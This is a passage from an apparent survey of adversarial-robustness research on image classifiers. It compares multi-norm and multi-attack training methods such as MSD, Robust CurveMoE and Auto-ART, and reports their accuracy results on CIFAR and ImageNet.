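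*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) instead keeps several expert subnetworks and combines them according to the input. Its union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on the 100-class ImageNet subset, compared with 35.8%. MSD, which dates from 2020, was thus within four points of the new method on both datasets in the newer paper's own tests. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to an existing multi-norm method and claims the highest union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets.

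In *Powerful & Generalizable, Why not both?*, Khamaiseh, Jost and colleagues (2025) vary the attack rather than the norm. They rotate through several attacks during training and use the strongest ones on the image classes that are easiest to fool. Their motivating example is an FGSM-trained network that failed under PGD and MI-FGSM. PGD training already avoids that failure, so the example gives little evidence of how much rotation adds to PGD training.

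Adding more kinds of attack to training can do harm. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks. In one experiment, the researchers trained an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network for three more epochs on one attack at a time. Training on norm-limited attacks improved resistance to most "semantic" attacks, a group that includes natural-looking corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks lowered resistance to norm-limited ones.

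Benchmark networks remain much less robust to unseen attacks than to seen ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several norms. Their average accuracy across norms was 12.3 points lower than under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. ℓ1 attacks consistently did the most damage to ℓ∞-trained models.

Training can close more of the gap when the defender knows the attacks in advance. On CIFAR-10, training with MSD against three known norms reduced the difference between ℓ∞ accuracy and union accuracy from 35 points to 1. In the three CIFAR-10 comparisons above, variation regularisation closed between a sixth and just over a quarter of the difference for attacks left out of training, leaving 35 to 56 points.
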